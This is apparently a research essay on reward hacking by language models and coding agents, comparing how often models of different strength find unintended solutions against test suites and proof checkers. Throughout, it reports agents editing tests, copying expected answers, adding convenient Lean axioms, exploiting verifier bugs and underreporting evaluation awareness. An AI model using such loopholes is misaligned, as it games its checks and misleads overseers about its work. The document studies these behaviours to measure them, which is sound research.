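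This measurement is close to the unintended share, although it leaves out programs that passed the visible tests despite ordinary bugs. A language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with human raters was moderate to substantial (kappa between 0.60 and 0.81 across HumanEval and a second benchmark). The kind of cheating also changed between tasks. On the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test program, whereas on HumanEval the models tailored their answers to the visible tests. Checking only for rewritten test programs would have missed this tailoring.

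### Measuring the effect with a proof checker

Countdown-Code tracks the rate of unintended solutions throughout training, but its models could rewrite the verifier. Tan protected the contracts from changes but examined too few programs to calculate a rate. Tracking the rate while protecting the contracts would show how often a model finds unintended solutions as it trains against a sound proof checker with weak contracts.

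An experimenter could save a copy of the model every 50 steps and have each copy write the same number of programs for the same held-out tasks. The experimenter would label the programs using fuller contracts withheld from the model, as in the proposed sampling experiment. A large pool of samples drawn before training would be important, because a loophole that appears once in 100 attempts may spread much faster than one that appears once in a million. Estimates of p and q for each task would show whether training had changed the mix of solutions or only brought in harder tasks.

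A second copy of the model should train on the same problems with the full contracts. If both copies later write trivial programs more often when given weak contracts, the loopholes in training cannot be the whole explanation. The held-out tasks should include loopholes both similar to and different from those in training, to show how far the habit generalizes.

Writing the fuller contracts would take most of the effort, since the extra computation is modest. Tan's first run called the verifier about 200,000 times. Checking one program for each of its 265 held-out tasks against a second contract, at each of the roughly 100 points where Tan measured the score, would take at most about 26,500 more calls.

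## Do stronger models find more unintended solutions or fewer?

Published results are mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that stronger language models generally cheat more on programming tasks that have no honest solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) reports that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less on programming tasks, most of which had an honest solution. Both studies used test suites as the verifier.

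A stronger model is usually better at finding both the intended solution and loopholes. It may be more or less likely to use a loophole it has found, depending on its training and instructions. The two results can both be right because some of these factors raise the rate of unintended solutions and others lower it.

### Two abilities and a disposition

Suppose a model finds the intended solution to a task with probability a and a loophole with probability b, and uses a loophole it has found with probability d. For simplicity, assume that the two discoveries are independent and that the model considers a loophole only when it has not found the intended solution. An attempt then produces an unintended solution with probability (1 − a)·b·d, and the unintended share is

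(1 − a)·b·d / [a + (1 − a)·b·d].

In this invented example, the weak model finds a loophole 20% of the time and the strong one 60% of the time. Each uses half of the loopholes it finds.

| Task | Model | Finds intended solution | Attempts giving an unintended solution | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 40% | 6% | 13% |
| Easy | Strong | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| Hard | Weak | 2% | 10% | 83% |
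| Hard | Strong | 10% | 27% | 73% |
| Impossible | Weak | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Impossible | Strong | 0% | 30% | 100% |

On the hard task, the strong model produces nearly three times as many unintended solutions as the weak one, but they make up a smaller share of its accepted solutions. In general, this share falls when the odds of finding the intended solution, a/(1 − a), grow by a larger factor than b·d does. A study that counts unintended solutions per attempt can therefore find an increase even when their share of accepted solutions falls.

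How often a model uses the loopholes it finds can matter more than both abilities. If training made the strong model use only 10% of them, the unintended share of its solutions on the hard task would drop from 73% to 35%.

### Tasks that models can often solve

Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a file for its program, most of the tests with their expected answers, and the script that ran them. It could read and edit everything in the folder, so it could copy the answers into its program or rewrite the script. To find cheating, Gabor and colleagues used withheld tests, a check for edited files, and model judges, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

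Nine of the problems are ambiguous, because their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The results for three commercial agents were:

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct program, 145 unambiguous problems | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Copied answers or altered tests, same problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
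| Heuristic program, same problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Copied answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

A heuristic program handles many of the test inputs without solving the general problem, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs. Most of Claude Code's heuristic programs failed the visible tests, so the verifier never accepted them. Among programs that passed those tests on unambiguous problems, 7 of Claude Code's 70 (10%) were heuristic or had copied answers, compared with 1 of Codex's 114 (0.9%) and none of Gemini's 92. Gemini altered the test script once, but that program was correct, so it isn't counted here.

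They then ran ten models in the same open-source agent framework. Overall, there was no significant trend in cheating by release date. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated far more than the others on unambiguous problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable and the newer models cheated less.

Gabor and colleagues caution that the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so cheating may have shifted to harder tasks. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of the problems it cannot solve. If it goes from solving 40% of the benchmark to 80%, its overall cheating rate falls from 3% to 1%, even though it is still just as likely to cheat on a problem it cannot solve.

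Other results with test suites and grading scripts also point to fewer unintended solutions from stronger models. In Thaman's tests, the two Claude models that exploited nothing had success rates of 86% and 89%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which used exploits in just under 1% of runs, had success rates of 76% and 80%. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and withheld tests.

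*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports some similar evidence from the proof checker Verus, where smaller fine-tuned models were especially prone to cheating, most often by changing the specification. One model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned the postconditions into preconditions, so the program could assume what it was supposed to guarantee. The paper gives no rates by model size, but weak models might cheat more because deleting a word takes much less skill than finding a proof. The empty-list program is just as easy to find, and Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early program repair tool, did return an empty list for a sorting task.

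### Tasks with no intended solution

Zhong and colleagues removed the intended solution by altering the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. The researchers told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any model whose program passed had broken the instructions.

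GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some of the methods took considerable skill. GPT-5 once wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Claude models mostly edited the tests.

Models also cheated more on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the surrounding code to cheat. Solving a task and getting around it therefore require some of the same skills, which would help explain why stronger models passed more of the impossible versions.

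But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were exceptions to the trend, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. There was no intended solution to find, so being better at finding one can't explain the difference. The newer models must have been less inclined to cheat, unless they were somehow worse at finding loopholes.

Further experiments showed that a model's disposition to cheat can change greatly while its ability stays the same. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The prompt wording did not significantly affect scores on the original problems, so the model was no less able to program. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests also brought cheating close to zero, but this was because a model cannot tailor its program to tests it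 has not seen.

Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a faulty test may be desirable, even when it violates the instructions. They also found far more cheating on their ambiguous problems than Zhong and colleagues found in a comparable setup on altered LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 cheated around 0% of the time. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to copy a valid expected answer than a wrong one.

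### Proving a statement and its negation

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, ran a related test with the proof checker Lean. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 a set of 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could make any problem trivial by adding a convenient axiom.

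Kim and colleagues count a translation error as *formalization gaming* if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whatever the model's reason for making it. An error that prevents a proof does not count. This definition avoids guesses about intent and fits the definition of an unintended solution, but it groups careless mistakes with deliberate ones.

In the main experiment, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. It attempted each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion true and once with instructions to prove it false, and it could also report failure. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs. If both succeed, at least one translation must be wrong, so researchers can detect the error without relying on hindsight.

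The models rarely succeeded at both proofs for the same problem. In the larger set, they did so on 7 to 11 of 203 problems, depending on the model and the prompt. After Kim and colleagues removed eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label, at most 4 such cases remained. In the other set, the models succeeded at both on 3 to 11 of 100 problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough made no significant difference. The models usually reported failure when the instructions directed them toward the wrong answer.

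Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming. This contrasts sharply with GPT-5's results on impossible programming tasks, though part of the difference may come from the option to report failure, just as the option to ask for help reduced gaming on the programming tasks. The test also misses cases where a model adds an unjustified axiom that makes only one of the two proofs possible, because the two runs then don't conflict.

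A second experiment separated translation from proof. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it was given them back and told to add a proof without changing anything else. Over three runs of all 303 problems, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases, about 12% of the total. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failing to prove the theorem without them. DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two cases, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

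GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handled one problem differently. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion, which made the proof trivial.

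Comparing the two stages revealed GPT-5's addition, but the language model that judged the translations did not detect DeepSeek-R1's error. The comparator tool would block all of GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because those are already in the specification when someone locks it.

The study cannot show whether stronger models game formalization more, because it compared only two models, from different companies, and neither was consistently more accurate. The result is also less certain because the judge missed an error in 6 of the 50 cases that Kim and colleagues checked manually.

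### Training against a flawed reward

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) compared models of different sizes after training them with reinforcement learning against an incomplete test suite. The suite had three known weaknesses, one of which was that a program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The paper classified a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on this suite and less than 10% on a complete one.

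They also measured how well each model understood the loopholes by showing it a fixed set of hacks. A model's understanding score is the share of hacks for which it could judge whether the program was correct, predict what a limited test suite would accept, and explain how the hack worked.

| Parameters | Hacks, as a share of all programs | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 0.10 |
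| 7 billion | 48% | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 65% | 0.78 |

The smallest model barely hacked. By the end of training, about 86% of the largest model's programs passed the incomplete suite, so roughly three quarters of its accepted programs were hacks. The difference between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models may not be due to size alone. The 14-billion model had instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), but the 7-billion model may not have, since its score matches the one Beigi and colleagues give elsewhere for a version without it. They also list a 32-billion model in their setup but report no result for it.

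How well a model understood a loophole did not always match how often it used it. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest understanding score in the comparison (0.82) but hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. In a separate experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a copy of the 14-billion-parameter model that was hacking 40% of the time and switched its reward to the complete test suite. Within 20 steps the hack rate fell to 6%, while the understanding score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

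The complete suite changed the model's tendency to use unintended solutions but barely reduced its ability to find them. A low rate of unintended solutions may therefore be weak evidence of what a model could do under a different reward.

The concern about capability predates these models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings with nine flawed reward functions. The agents were scored only by a numerical reward, without a proof checker or test suite. With five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the decline was abrupt.

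In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, but the designers wanted short journeys. Smaller agents merged onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped at the entrance, so traffic on the highway stayed fast while their own cars didn't move.

Greater capability did no such harm with the other four rewards. A flawed reward is harmless as long as pursuing it also serves the true objective. In an Atari game, for example, one reward favoured surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

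### More unintended solutions, but a smaller share

The difference between counts and shares also appears in real data. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The verifier compared final answers with an answer key. A panel of language models then judged whether each solution derived its answer or took a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search.

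The table shows five of the eleven models. The last column is the difference between each model's accuracy before and after removing shortcuts.

| Model | Right answers | Shortcuts among right answers | Right answers by shortcut, out of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
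| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 10.1% |

GPT-5.5 got more than twice as many answers by shortcut as GPT-4.1 did, but the share of its right answers that came from shortcuts was less than half of GPT-4.1's. The fall in this share comes mostly from the two weakest models. Among the other nine, the share ranges from 8.2% to 23.9% and has no clear relation to accuracy.

Weaker models were more likely to take shortcuts when they could not solve a problem properly (the correlation with accuracy was −0.86). GPT-4.1 did so 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%. But stronger models' shortcuts led to the right answer more often, about 43% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 compared with about 7% for GPT-4.1.

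Some of the labels are debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, searched nearby for primes and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the expected number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so the product proves that the answer is right.

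Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified but wrongly flagged only 17% of the proper solutions. If those error rates applied to all problems, correcting for them would lower any observed rate below about 30% and make Gemini's 8.2% negative. The panel flagged just 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate clearly varies. The modest differences among the stronger models are therefore unreliable.

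### Is the intended solution within reach?

These results can be reconciled if capability lowers the rate of unintended solutions where the model can reach the intended one, and can raise it where the model cannot. This explanation fits EvilGenie, where the same agents that rarely copied answers on solvable problems did so on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the 44% is roughly 14% to 79%. The explanation also fits the study by Ren and colleagues, where shortcuts rose from 2.2% of solutions on easy problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on expert-level ones. It also fits the earlier comparison of thinking and direct models on LiveFMBench, where thinking produced many more genuine proofs.

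Ren and colleagues also tested prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let models decline to answer. One such prompt raised the share of contest mathematics problems that models solved properly from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models had been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve. Across the full set of hard problems, the strictest prompt reduced shortcuts from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%. Models mostly declined to answer instead, and the share of problems solved properly fell from 34.7% to 31.3%.

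The training results of Beigi and colleagues do not fit this pattern. Their 14-billion-parameter model passed the complete test suite 49% of the time at its peak, but only 12% by the end of training, as hacks replaced working programs. The model could find many of the intended solutions, but training had led it to usually exploit the loophole instead.

The clearest mismatch comes from much newer models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks verified by test suites. On many tasks, an agent could look up the official fix in the project's stored history. Language models judged whether each passing run had deliberately exploited a shortcut like this. A task counts as a violation if they flagged any of the model's passing runs on it.

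On 49 tasks that both models passed, the violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. On 25 of those tasks, only Fable 5 had a confirmed violation. OpenAI's models showed the same pattern. On 104 tasks, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which committed violations on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without one. If a weaker model could solve these tasks honestly, the stronger one probably could too, but looking up the answer was easier.

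The next models reversed the trend. Fable 5.1 committed violations on 11% of the tasks it passed, and GPT-6 Astra committed none. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%, so Fable 5.1 apparently solved many tasks honestly where Fable 5 had looked up the solution. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because access to the stored history and the internet may have differed between runs.

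A stronger model may therefore find more unintended solutions or fewer, even when it can find the intended one. Which happens also depends on whether the loophole takes less effort than the intended solution and whether the model tends to use it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

An experimenter could estimate the three quantities separately by giving each model the same tasks in three forms. With Dafny contracts, the first form would use the full contract, and the success rate would estimate a. The second would use a weakened contract and ask for a program that satisfies it without doing the intended job, which would estimate b. The third would use the weakened contract with ordinary instructions. If a model solves 60% of tasks under the full contract, finds a loophole in 50% when asked,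 and returns unintended solutions to 10% under ordinary instructions, then d is 0.10/(0.40 × 0.50), or 50%.

That estimate assumes the model uses loopholes only when it is stuck. The experimenter could check this by counting unintended solutions on tasks the model reliably solves under the full contract. All three estimates should use the same loopholes, because Roth and colleagues found that models responded differently even to planted bugs of the same type.

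## Can rates be compared across generations of tools?

Studies such as ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie give every model the same tasks. But tracking the share of unintended solutions over a decade means comparing figures from different studies, which usually differ in much more than the tools. Published rates from different generations therefore cannot be compared directly. Rerunning the old tools removes many, but not all, of the confounds, which are changes that accompany optimizer strength and could themselves explain a change in the rate.

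### Repaired specifications

A benchmark can keep its name while its specifications change. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean theorem statements with software that checks for common mistakes, such as dividing by a number that could be zero, which Lean allows and evaluates as zero. The audit covered 13 published variants of the collections, containing 10,318 problems with duplicates counted separately.

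The software produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person has to check, but 398 are certified defects, such as statements with a counterexample. Half of these defects are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and a prover could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. Because the defects are spread so unevenly, an average rate would mean little.

The variants of miniF2F show how much depends on the version:

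| Variant of miniF2F | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's Lean 4 version, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| Yang's Lean 4 version, later | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2, complete version | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |

Yang's later version has more findings but fewer certified defects, so the number of findings doesn't reliably indicate the number of real errors. In the 2023 version, the software found counterexamples to five statements, so the highest legitimate score is 99.0%. The best provers now exceed 99% on miniF2F, so the choice of version can affect scores as much as the choice of prover.

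Defects in a benchmark's statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then proved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover-8B proved 2, up from none for both. Other defects had made statements too easy. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, lowered provers' pass rates, though the researchers give no figures.

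Both kinds of repair tend to lower the share of solutions that are unintended. Correcting an impossible statement lets provers find intended solutions, and correcting a weak one removes unintended solutions. A new tool tested on a repaired benchmark will therefore tend to have a lower unintended share than an old tool tested on the original, even if both are equally prone to using loopholes.

One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal statement assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero counts as a period in Lean. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a model could prove the theorem without any combinatorics. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement, so a later model cannot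 use this loophole.

A controlled comparison runs both tools on the same frozen file with the same version of mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Freezing the file is not enough, because mathlib changes too. When ProofNet first appeared, mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set", so ProofNet included its own. A later version uses mathlib's definition, which comes with many more ready-made lemmas. The two definitions are equivalent, but one may be much easier for a prover to work with. Papers often do not state which variant of ProofNet they used, in which case rerunning the old tool may be the only way to get a comparable figure.

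### Patched verifiers

According to de Moura, Kumar published the Collatz "disproof" on 25 July 2026, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel on 28 July. A study that ran Lean on 27 July would therefore have classified the same file differently from one that ran it on 29 July. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the disproof as a playful stunt for the launch of Kumar's company. If so, the disproof is evidence about the verifier and should not count as a search that produced an unintended solution.

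The kernel also changed on 22 July, when Lean's developers fixed a different bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). After the Collatz case, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes, which the developers also fixed.

Earlier versions had other weaknesses. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), another Lean user, Niels Voss, listed loopholes going back to 2023. One allowed a proof of a false statement without any sign of it in Lean's list of the axioms used. It can be hard to tell which loopholes were open to an old tool. For instance, Voss recalled that Lean 4.13 had accidentally fixed the bug behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2's invalid proofs, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to Lean 4.20.

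Patches remove known loopholes, so they tend to make later tools look better. But later tools may find bugs that nobody has noticed, and researchers may count the resulting proofs as intended.

Rechecking the old tool's saved proofs with a current verifier would remove some of this bias. However, a valid old proof may fail to compile in a new version of Lean just because someone has renamed a lemma. Researchers can avoid this by compiling the proof in its original version of Lean and checking the result with an up-to-date external kernel. Rechecking also cannot show what the old tool would have done if the verifier had rejected its first false proof. The tool might have gone on to find a valid one, so it is better to repeat the whole search.

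### Flaws that only strong provers reveal

A stronger prover can make a benchmark look worse by revealing flaws that were always there. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere maintain, including 1,642 open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics:

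| Source of the error | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the text, such as leaving out a hypothesis | 140 |
| Overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 |
| Missing an unstated convention | 23 |
| Copying an error from the literature | 15 |
| Misplacing brackets or similar syntax | 9 |
| Formalizing a mathematical mistake in the source | 1 |

One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, this includes the coefficients above the polynomial's degree, which are all zero, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

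DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. When the maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements. Any claimed solution to an open problem is also checked by hand. The number of known flaws therefore grows as provers get stronger, even if nobody adds a flawed statement.

Labelling each prover's proofs using only the flaws known at the time can exaggerate a rise in unintended solutions. Suppose a weak prover exploits 10 flawed statements, but people know about only 2 of the flaws when they label its proofs. Later, a strong prover exploits 30, and people recognize 24. The recorded number rises twelvefold, while the true number only triples. Relabelling the weak prover's proofs with the later list of flaws would help, but flaws that some prover had exposed would still be overrepresented on that list. Auditing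 a random sample of statements, including those that no tool has proved, avoids that bias.

*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of a frozen set of 100 statements, sampled at random from those not listed as open problems. The audit found 14 statements that did not match their sources. Four were impossible to prove, three were weaker than intended, and seven had changed meaning without becoming easier. The 14 are a lower bound, because the audit may have missed some.

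If only the three weakened statements can yield unintended solutions, they also limit the share that this set can reveal. The last column below assumes that a tool proves all three:

| Tool | Statements proved | Highest possible unintended share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tools | 22.2% | 13.5% |
| AlphaProof, 1,000 simulations | 43.1% | 7.0% |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 simulations | 48.7% | 6.2% |
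| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 68.0% | 4.4% |

The maximum unintended share falls as the tools improve, because they prove more statements while the number of loopholes stays the same. A fall in the unintended share on such a set may therefore be due more to the set than to the tools. The maximums would be more than three times as high if a study also counted proofs of the seven altered statements as unintended.

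The maintainers never change a released snapshot and put corrections into the next version, so anyone reporting a result should name both the set and the release. They also run AlphaProof on new statements before accepting them, which tends to remove loopholes that AlphaProof can find but may leave others. Comparing AlphaProof with a different prover on these statements could therefore make AlphaProof look less prone to unintended solutions than it is.

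Detection software changes as well. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, revised its automated monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Counts from two versions of the monitor would not be comparable. A model judge's accuracy also depends on its settings. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify errors in Lean statements, it was right in 39.1% of its judgments without extended reasoning and 54.6% with it. Researchers should run one detector on every tool's saved solutions.

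### Tasks that were not defects

Later checks can change a comparison between tools, as happened in automated program repair. The developers of GenProg, one of the best-known early tools, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs, and other researchers tested their own tools on the same defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that 36 of the 105 were not defects. In those cases, the programmers had deliberately changed what the software did, and the test that supposedly exposed the defect was checking for the new behaviour.

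A tool has little chance of finding the intended solution to such a task, since it would have to invent a new feature from a few tests. Long and Rinard therefore excluded the 36 deliberate changes from their later experiments. The difference is large relative to the number of correct patches:

| Tool | Reported fixed | With a patch that passes the tests | Correct, all tasks | Correct, 69 real defects |
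|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | 2 |

The best control is to remove invalid tasks from every tool's results and to publish the scores both with and without them.

Task sets also change when researchers replace a benchmark that has become too easy. If an old prover's score comes from miniF2F and a new one's from research-level problems, the new prover faces harder tasks, where unintended solutions often make up a larger share of accepted solutions. The comparison should use only tasks that appear in both sets, so the sets need to overlap.

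### Labels that changed after publication

GenProg's score fell from 55 to 18 because of a flaw in the testing, not because of deliberate changes. Some of the test scripts didn't check a program's output, only that it had finished with an exit code of 0, which normally means that no error occurred. Qi and colleagues ran the patches properly and found that, for 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches passed the test suite.

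Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2 of the 18 defects that had a passing patch, which left 16 (89%) without a correct one. For each incorrect patch, they had a test that showed it was wrong. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a line or returning from a function early. They also wrote Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as any of the three older tools.

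Without the re-examination, program repair would seem to have got worse from GenProg to Prophet. GenProg's original score was 52%, while in Long and Rinard's experiments the first patch Prophet found was correct for 15 of 69 defects, or 22%. With consistent labels and tasks, GenProg has 1 correct repair and Prophet has 15.

The shares of unintended solutions are not comparable either. Prophet's 32% in its standard search space covers only the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one search space, while GenProg's 89% includes tasks where it could not have found a correct patch.

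Researchers may also label the same solution differently because they judge it against different versions of the intended problem. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* lists the same result as a successful proof and notes that the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis that the proof did not need. The two accounts may concern different flaws, but one study could count the proof as unintended and another as intended. Researchers should decide in advance, in writing, whether to judge solutions against Erdős's original problem or the wording on the website where the formalizers found it.

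Researchers can relabel old solutions only if someone kept them. Qi and colleagues could examine GenProg because its developers had published its patches and test scripts. They had to leave out PAR, another prominent tool, because they could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

### Budgets, scaffolds and training

A new tool often comes with a larger budget and better software around it. On the frozen set of 100 *Formal Conjectures* statements, giving AlphaProof 16 times as many simulations raised its score by 5.6 percentage points. Letting language models use tools, including running Lean to check their proofs, made a much larger difference:

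| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

Adding tools raised scores by 29 to 36 points, while the best and worst of these models differed by only about 12 points without tools. Comparing an old model without tools to a new one with them would therefore mostly measure the effect of the tools. These scores count accepted proofs, so they show how much search strength can change but not how the share of unintended solutions changes. Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the tools by running both models with the old software and both with the new, using the same computation budget.

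Training data also changes between generations. *Formal Conjectures* has another frozen set of 100 statements, all listed as open problems when the maintainers released it. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, 3 of them because the answer was already in the literature. A later model's training data may include some of these solutions. The model can then reproduce an intended proof instead of finding one, which lowers its share of unintended solutions without improving its search.

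Models can learn about loopholes in the same way. According to De Moura, Kumar could not rule out that the AI model behind the Collatz file had seen a public report of a bug in a second kernel. Using tasks written after both tools' training cutoffs helps control for recalled solutions, and researchers should also keep any planted loopholes private.

Safety training is harder to separate from strength, because developers may change both in the same release. For example, it is unclear why Claude Fable 5.1 has a low violation rate on SWE-bench Pro. A developer could test one model before and after safety training, but outside researchers usually have only the finished models. They can report how the releases differ but should not attribute the difference to capability alone.

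### Models that recognize a test

Newer models may also behave differently because they are better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports on AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore have suggested that awareness was falling.

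The trend isn't uniform. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found less unprompted awareness in a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Suppose two models return unintended solutions in 10% of accepted cases during ordinary work, but in only 2% when they recognize a test. If the older model recognizes 20% of tests and the newer one 80%, their rates measured in testing will be 8.4% and 3.6%. The newer model will look much safer, although both have the same rate in ordinary work.

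Rerunning the models does not help, because a model that can recognize when it is being tested can still do so on a rerun. Researchers can make the tasks resemble ordinary work and run each one with two prompts, one that calls it a test and one that presents it as a real request. If a model's share of unintended solutions differs widely between the prompts, its measured rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. A small difference is less informative, since the model may disregard both descriptions. Older repair tools like GenProg cannot recognize when they are being tested, so this problem does not affect their results.

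### A protocol for comparing generations

An experiment that controls for most of these confounds could go as follows:

1. Choose a set of tasks and audit every one. Write a full specification for each, then make a weaker version by removing one clause.
2. Lock the tasks, specifications, libraries and verifier, and write down the labelling rule before running any tool.
3. Run the old and new tools at the same low, medium and high doses, using both versions of each specification.
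4. Save every accepted solution, and label the solutions without knowing which tool or dose produced them.
5. Compare results within each task before combining them.

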